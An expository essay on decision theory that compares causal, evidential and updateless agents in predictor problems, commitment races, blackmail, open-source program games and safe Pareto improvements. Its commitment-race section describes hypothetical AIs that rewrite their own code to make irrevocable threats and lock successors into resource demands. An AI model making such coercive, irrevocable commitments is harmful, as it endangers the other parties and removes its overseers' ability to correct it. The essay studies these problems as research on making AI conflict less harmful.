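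Spencer thinks Room 1 is a sensible choice for an agent that knows it follows CDT, just as someone with a brain lesion that made them pick terrible options would be right to avoid having options. The agent's fault is that it needs such protection, since a perfectly rational agent never has to guard against its own future choices. A defender of CDT cannot treat this case as a game between successive selves, as they can with the insurance, because the earlier and later selves do not disagree. If the agent thinks A and B equally likely to contain the $100, both selves value every course of action in Room 2 at more than $35.

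This argument doesn't depend on one-boxing. Spencer and Wells themselves combine two-boxing in Newcomb's problem with taking the envelope, which may be an uncomfortable position. In *Newcomb, Frustrated*, Borchert and Spencer use a hybrid of the two problems to show how hard it is to defend both choices.

Rothfus (2022), in *A plan-based causal decision theory*, traces the trouble in the two rooms to an awkward discrepancy in how causal decision theorists value present and future acts. Rothfus proposes a version of CDT that values both in the same way and therefore respects the Guaranteed Principle in Spencer's problem. But Rothfus also shows that this isn't enough to make CDT respect the principle in general. (EDT isn't free of such problems either. An earlier paper by Rothfus, among the works that *A plan-based causal decision theory* (2022) cites, finds that its followers can also fall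 into incoherent sequences of choices.)

Spencer had considered a similar repair, in which "enter Room 2 and take box A" counts as a single option. CDT values at least one such option at $50 or more, so the agent prefers Room 2. Spencer rejects the repair because an agent standing outside the rooms can choose only a door. The repair would also cost the agent money, because an agent that enters Room 2 to take a box will almost certainly find it empty if the Frustrater is nearly perfect, while an ordinary CDT agent chooses Room 1 and gets $35.

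### Treating later acts as one's own to choose

An agent that plans ahead can predict its later acts, as ordinary CDT does, or choose them now as parts of a plan. Choosing them sounds more like being in charge of one's life. These are the average results when CDT does each, next to those of a UDT agent, which lets the forecast vary with its policy:

| Problem | CDT predicts its later act | CDT chooses a whole plan | UDT |
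|---|---|---|---|
| Spencer's insurance case | −$15 | −$45 | $55 |
| Newcomb Insurance with a coin | $125 | $75 | $125 |
| Boxes with a $0.20 opt-out | −$0.20 | −$0.25 | $0 |
| Two rooms, nearly perfect Frustrater | $35 | about $0 | $40 |

CDT does worse in every row when it treats its later acts as choices than when it predicts them. If it predicts them, it takes into account that the predictor has probably foreseen them, so it can at least protect itself. It loses that protection when it treats them as choices, because it then takes the forecast as fixed. In Newcomb's problem, CDT could safely choose a plan on Monday because the predictor hadn't yet examined it.

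A causal decision theorist can reply that the last column is another version of the "why ain'cha rich?" argument. When a UDT agent takes the envelope from a reliable Frustrater, each box usually holds $50, so by CDT's standard the agent has given up $10, even though it leaves with more money than the CDT agent in Room 1.

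## When the predictor can also commit

Each problem so far has fixed the predictor's rule in advance. Even the seller who wanted the buyer's money filled the two boxes by a rule the buyer knew. But a predictor with goals of its own may want to choose its rule. Each side would then like to commit to a policy and leave the other to adapt.

### Two drivers on one road

In Chicken, the game in which Alice might meet a crazy driver, each of the two drivers can dare (keep going) or swerve. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use these payoffs, with A's given first:

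| | B dares | B swerves |
|---|---|---|
| A dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| A swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

Let q be A's probability that B will dare. A's expected payoff is 5 − 14q from daring and 3 − 2q from swerving, so A should dare if q is below 1/6. If A throws its steering wheel out of the window and B sees this, B gets −9 by daring and 1 by swerving, so B swerves and A gets 5. If both throw out their wheels at the same time, both get −9.

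Economists would call the driver without a wheel a Stackelberg leader, after Heinrich von Stackelberg's model of a firm that commits to an output before its rival chooses one. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces the idea that an irreversible commitment can serve as a threat to Thomas Schelling's 1956 discussion. The order of commitments also matters with more than two players. In a three-player example from *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023), one player gains from a threat, but another can cancel the threat by committing first.

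A driver doesn't need to act first if its rival can predict what it will do. Alice's policy of driving straight on made a normal driver swerve, even though that driver moved first. Alice was the leader because the other driver responded to her policy. Newcomb's problem works the same way, since the agent acts last but the predictor responds to what the agent is going to do.

*Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (2014) applies this to games in which players take turns. The standard solution assumes, as two-boxers do, that earlier moves would have been the same if a later player had chosen differently. The paper's alternative assumes, as one-boxers do, that the earlier players would have foreseen the different choice.

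### When forecasting is a handicap

Soares and Fallenstein describe a game by Vladimir Slepnev in which the better predictor loses. A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. The agent can simulate the human completely. The human knows this and writes 9, trusting the agent to foresee it. The agent does, and writes 1.

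Agent Simulates Predictor, the version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can calculate the forecast before choosing, has a similar structure. *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* gives two exact models of it, using two axiom systems, Peano arithmetic (PA) and the stronger set theory ZFC, which can prove that everything PA proves is true. The agent looks for a proof that one of its acts leads to $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000 and finally $0, and performs the first act for which it finds such a proof. The predictor fills the opaque box if it can prove that the agent one-boxes.

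Suppose the predictor can search through PA proofs of any length, while the agent searches through ZFC proofs up to some large limit. The agent can't follow the predictor's whole search, but it can prove that it one-boxes if and only if PA proves that the agent one-boxes. It can therefore prove that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000. It finds no proof that either act leads to $1,001,000, so it one-boxes and gets the million.

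If the two search methods are swapped, the agent has enough computing power to run the predictor's whole search and see how it ends. If the box is full, the agent can prove that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000, so it takes both. If the box is empty, the best result it can prove is $1,000 for taking both, so it takes both again. The predictor's stronger axioms let it prove that the agent takes both boxes in either case, so it leaves the box empty.

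A commenter notes that this agent can't prove from its axioms that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so one could argue that it is right to two-box. Even if so, the agent gets only $1,000. It would do better to commit to one-boxing before it calculates the forecast, and Demski's approach of choosing a policy early allows this. But a predictor that chooses its own policy has the same reason to choose early. Demski expects play between two such agents to change dramatically if they fix their policies at different stages of their reasoning.

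### Commitment races

Suppose both drivers in Chicken can forecast each other. Each can commit to daring regardless of its forecast, or it can wait, make a forecast and choose the best reply. If one commits and the other waits, the one that commits gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both commit, they get −9 each. If both wait, neither has a commitment to reply to, so assume they toss a coin for the right of way, which gives each an average of 3. These are the payoffs in the original table, so the choice between committing and waiting is itself a game of Chicken, and better forecasting won't let the drivers avoid it.

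Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes agents that choose acts purely for their expected consequences, so they don't care whether their present options are the result of someone's bullying. They threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless they have a reputation to protect. When two such agents interact, each therefore gains by committing before it learns about the other's commitments. The advantage depends on what each agent knows when it commits, not on which commits first, because an agent will adapt to a commitment it already knows about but can't adapt to one it doesn't.

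Let c be the chance that the other driver commits without looking. Committing is worth 5 − 14c and waiting is worth 3 − 2c, so committing is better if c is below 1/6. A driver who puts c at 10% expects 3.6 from committing and 2.8 from waiting. If both drivers think this, both commit and they crash. The power to commit leaves even drivers with accurate beliefs worse off. If each commits with probability 1/6, neither gains by changing, but they crash in one meeting out of 36 and average 2.67 each, instead of the 3 they would get if neither committed.

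*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni 2026, Center on Long-Term Risk) gives a similar example with two AIs. Each can bind a successor to demanding 60% of some resource, but verifying what the other has done takes time, so both may lock in the demand before either learns that the other has done the same.

Parties that commit can end up fighting even if each demands only what it considers fair. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that think about game theory for a while and then alter themselves to punish bullies. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose A and B have $100 to divide, they get nothing if they disagree, and B has no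 use for more than $50. The Nash solution gives them $50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A $66.67 and B $33.33, two-thirds of the most each could get. If A insists on $66.67 and B on $50, their demands add up to $116.67, so they fight.

Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may commit before they are wise enough to see this danger. They would all gain if everyone learned more before committing, but each gains individually by committing sooner. People seldom get into such fights, but people are bad at binding themselves. Kokotajlo mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. An AI that can rewrite its own code could make a threat like that irrevocable. Kokotajlo isn't certain that the problem is a big one, and it depends on agents being able to make such commitments and prove them to each other.

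Updateless agents seem especially vulnerable when the predictor can also commit. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once, and an agent that does so early bases them on a prior that reflects little knowledge. The proof that a UDT agent never gains by binding itself doesn't help, because it takes the value of each policy as given, and here that value depends on a policy the predictor is still choosing.

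An optimistic reply from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), originally held that an agent can resist this kind of influence by not simulating the other until it has committed. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The remaining claim is that the proposal stops a small overlap between two sides' demands from leading to disaster. Not simulating the other does protect an agent from being a follower, but if both agents do this, they commit in ignorance of each other, as the drivers do when they crash.

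### Refusing to pay

A threat is a commitment to do something harmful unless the other side gives in. In Soares and Fallenstein's Counterfactual Blackmail, a researcher reads an agent's source code and predicts its behaviour perfectly. The researcher can release the same virus as in Retro Blackmail. The virus costs both of them $150 million unless the agent pays the researcher $100 million. This time the prediction is based on the agent's current code rather than an outdated copy.

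Once the virus is out, CDT compares losing $100 million with losing $150 million and recommends paying. EDT makes the same comparison. The researcher foresees the payment and releases the virus. If r is the probability that the agent will pay, releasing it is worth

r × $100 million − (1 − r) × $150 million

to the researcher. This is positive only if r is above 60%, and the researcher in the story is cautious enough to want more certainty than that. An agent with a policy of refusing makes r zero, so the researcher has no motive to release the virus and the agent loses nothing.

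A policy of refusal also protects an agent from a trick that works on EDT but not on CDT. In Evidential Blackmail, the agent gives a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. The researcher knows whether there is a scandal, and asks for $100 million if exactly one of two things is true: there is a scandal, or the agent will pay when asked. An EDT agent that receives the request reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal, so it pays. On average this policy loses

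0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million

while an agent that refuses loses only 0.004 × $150 million, or $600,000. CDT refuses because paying can't prevent a scandal.

Refusing removes the motive for a threat only if the threatener responds to the victim's policy. Suppose a share u of researchers will release the virus regardless of the agent's policy, perhaps because they can't read its code or have already committed themselves. A paying agent loses $100 million to every researcher it meets. A refusing agent loses an average of u × $150 million per researcher, which is less if u is below two-thirds. But when a refusing agent meets the virus, its policy has failed to deter that researcher, and it loses $50 million more than it would by paying.

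Refusing researchers who respond to refusals and paying those who don't looks better still, but it gives any researcher who wants money a reason to commit, before looking at the agent's code, to releasing the virus. That researcher is responding to the agent's policy, so the agent ought to refuse, but it may be unable to tell such a researcher from one who would have released the virus anyway.

A 2026 exchange in the comments on *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* concerned the same point. A reader expected smart agents to solve the problem with policies that sometimes give in to threats without encouraging them. For example, suppose an even split of $100 is fair and someone demands $60. If the other side accepts with a probability just below 5/6, the demander averages slightly less than $50 and gains nothing by being greedy. DiGiovanni replied that such a policy deters only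 people who know about it. Someone may have committed to the demand earlier, expecting to face a different policy. The two sides then still reach a deal about five times in six, so the policy limits the damage. It can't help if both sides have already locked in demands of $60.

### Programs that read each other

A commitment can also depend on what the other side does. In the prisoner's dilemma from Soares and Fallenstein, mutual cooperation is worth 2 to each player and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0. If player A promises to cooperate unconditionally, player B still does better by defecting, which gets B 3 instead of 2. But if A commits to copying B's choice, B gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so B cooperates. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes that such conditional commitments are more powerful than unconditional ones but typically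 much harder to construct, probably because they require binding oneself to more complicated behaviour.

Two players who each wait to copy the other would wait forever. Each can instead make its commitment conditional on the other's, a scheme that *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) attributes to Kalai and colleagues. This requires the players to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical.

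In the purest version, each player submits a program that reads the other's program and then acts. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, explain how this changes the prisoner's dilemma. CliqueBot, a program by Moshe Tennenholtz, cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 2, and a player who switches programs gets at most 1. This is a *program equilibrium*, meaning neither player can gain by submitting a different program. But CliqueBot would defect even against a copy of itself with one extra space.

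DupocBot is more flexible. It cooperates if it can prove, within a limit on the length of the proof, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if the limit is high enough, even though each seems to need the other to go first. If there were a short enough proof that they cooperate, both would find it and cooperate, so such a proof would make the claim true. By Löb's theorem, which also explains why the agent doesn't cross the troll's bridge, the claim is therefore provable.

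CupodBot cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Duclaux and colleagues used a symmetry argument to solve the open problem of what happens when it meets DupocBot. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, and turns any proof into another of the same length. The two programs must therefore make opposite choices. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so DupocBot defects while CupodBot cooperates and gets 0.

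A program can also run its opponent instead of looking for proofs. The ε-grounded Fair Bot cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. The chance of cooperating outright keeps the chain of simulations from going on forever. Someone who always defects against this program averages 3ε + (1 − ε), or 1 + 2ε, which is less than the 2 from mutual cooperation if ε is below one half. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, shows that the program also cooperates with programs that rely on proofs, so the players don't need to agree on a method beforehand. The program works less well with three players. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) points out that each simulation then starts an average of 2 − 2ε new ones, so the simulations multiply if ε is small.

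Reading programs is hard in practice. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), the top finishers in a 2013 tournament ignored their opponents' code because the methods for analysing it were so fragile. It may be getting easier, since the best language models in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) scored above 85% on a test of reasoning about such programs.

Players also rarely see each other's whole program. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always switch to a program that looks the same to their opponent but acts differently, the only stable outcomes in which neither player randomises are those of the ordinary game, so both defect. Seeing part of a program therefore helps only if that part shows what the program will do. In their experiments, greater transparency led to more cooperation.

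In Chicken, the drivers can have complete access to each other's programs and still not know who should swerve. The prisoner's dilemma has an obvious outcome for both players to aim for, but Chicken has many possible agreements. Programs that read each other can make almost any of these agreements stable, provided each driver gets at least what it could guarantee itself. If each driver submits a program that accepts only a payoff of 5 for that driver, they crash.

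### Making a clash cheaper

The drivers could agree to toss a coin for the right of way. But if each expects the other to swerve, each expects to get 5 without an agreement, so neither wants a coin toss worth 3. They also have a reason to exaggerate their confidence when they negotiate.

A *safe Pareto improvement* is meant to avoid this difficulty. It is a change to how the parties bargain that leaves nobody worse off, whatever their original strategies were. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example, B also has the option to concede, which gives A 8 and B 0. B would never choose this on its own, because swerving always pays B more. Before the drivers set off, they sign a binding agreement. Each will secretly write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and what they write will determine what they do and who pays whom. The resulting payoffs are:

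| | B writes "dare" | B writes "swerve" |
|---|---|---|
| A writes "dare" | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| A writes "swerve" | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

Unless both write "dare", B concedes and A hands over 3, 4 or 5 of its 8. If both write "dare", they hold a lottery in which they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, for an average payoff of −2.

Every payoff in the new table is 2.5 more than half the original. As a result, A should write "dare" if the probability that B will do so is below 1/6, as before. The drivers don't have to agree about who would have won. If they write down what they would have done on the road, neither ends up worse off on average, and both get −2 where they would have got −9.

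The risk of a crash gives drivers a reason not to write "dare". Suppose the agreement instead had both drivers swerve whenever both wrote "dare", for 3 each. A driver would then get more by writing "dare" than "swerve" if the other wrote "swerve", and the same if the other wrote "dare". Both would probably write "dare" and get 3, so a driver who had expected to get 5 on the road wouldn't sign.

The method assumes that people will play the new game as they would have played the old one, which is plausible but not certain. It also needs enforceable agreements. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) focuses on commitments that others can check afterwards, so that courts or the players' reputations can enforce them. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's tests on randomly generated games, letting players pay each other made safe improvements more common and larger.

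DiGiovanni describes two other forms. In a simulated conflict, the parties bargain as they otherwise would, but if they fail to agree, they accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. With a surrogate goal, an agent makes its successor care about a new goal slightly more than the original, in the hope that anyone who threatens the successor will target the new goal. If such a threat fails and the threatener carries it out, the original goal is unharmed.

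The parties still have to choose the same improvement. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) proposes programs that follow their original strategies unless both name the same improvement. If they name different ones, the original conflict goes ahead. People might also demand more if conflict would be less harmful, so others may agree only if they can verify that taking part won't lead to higher demands against them.

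The published proofs that agents would individually choose such an improvement assume that they commit independently of one another, although DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the core argument doesn't need this assumption. Surrogate goals arguably work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments, so an agent that commits to a demand too early may lose the chance to make a clash less harmful.
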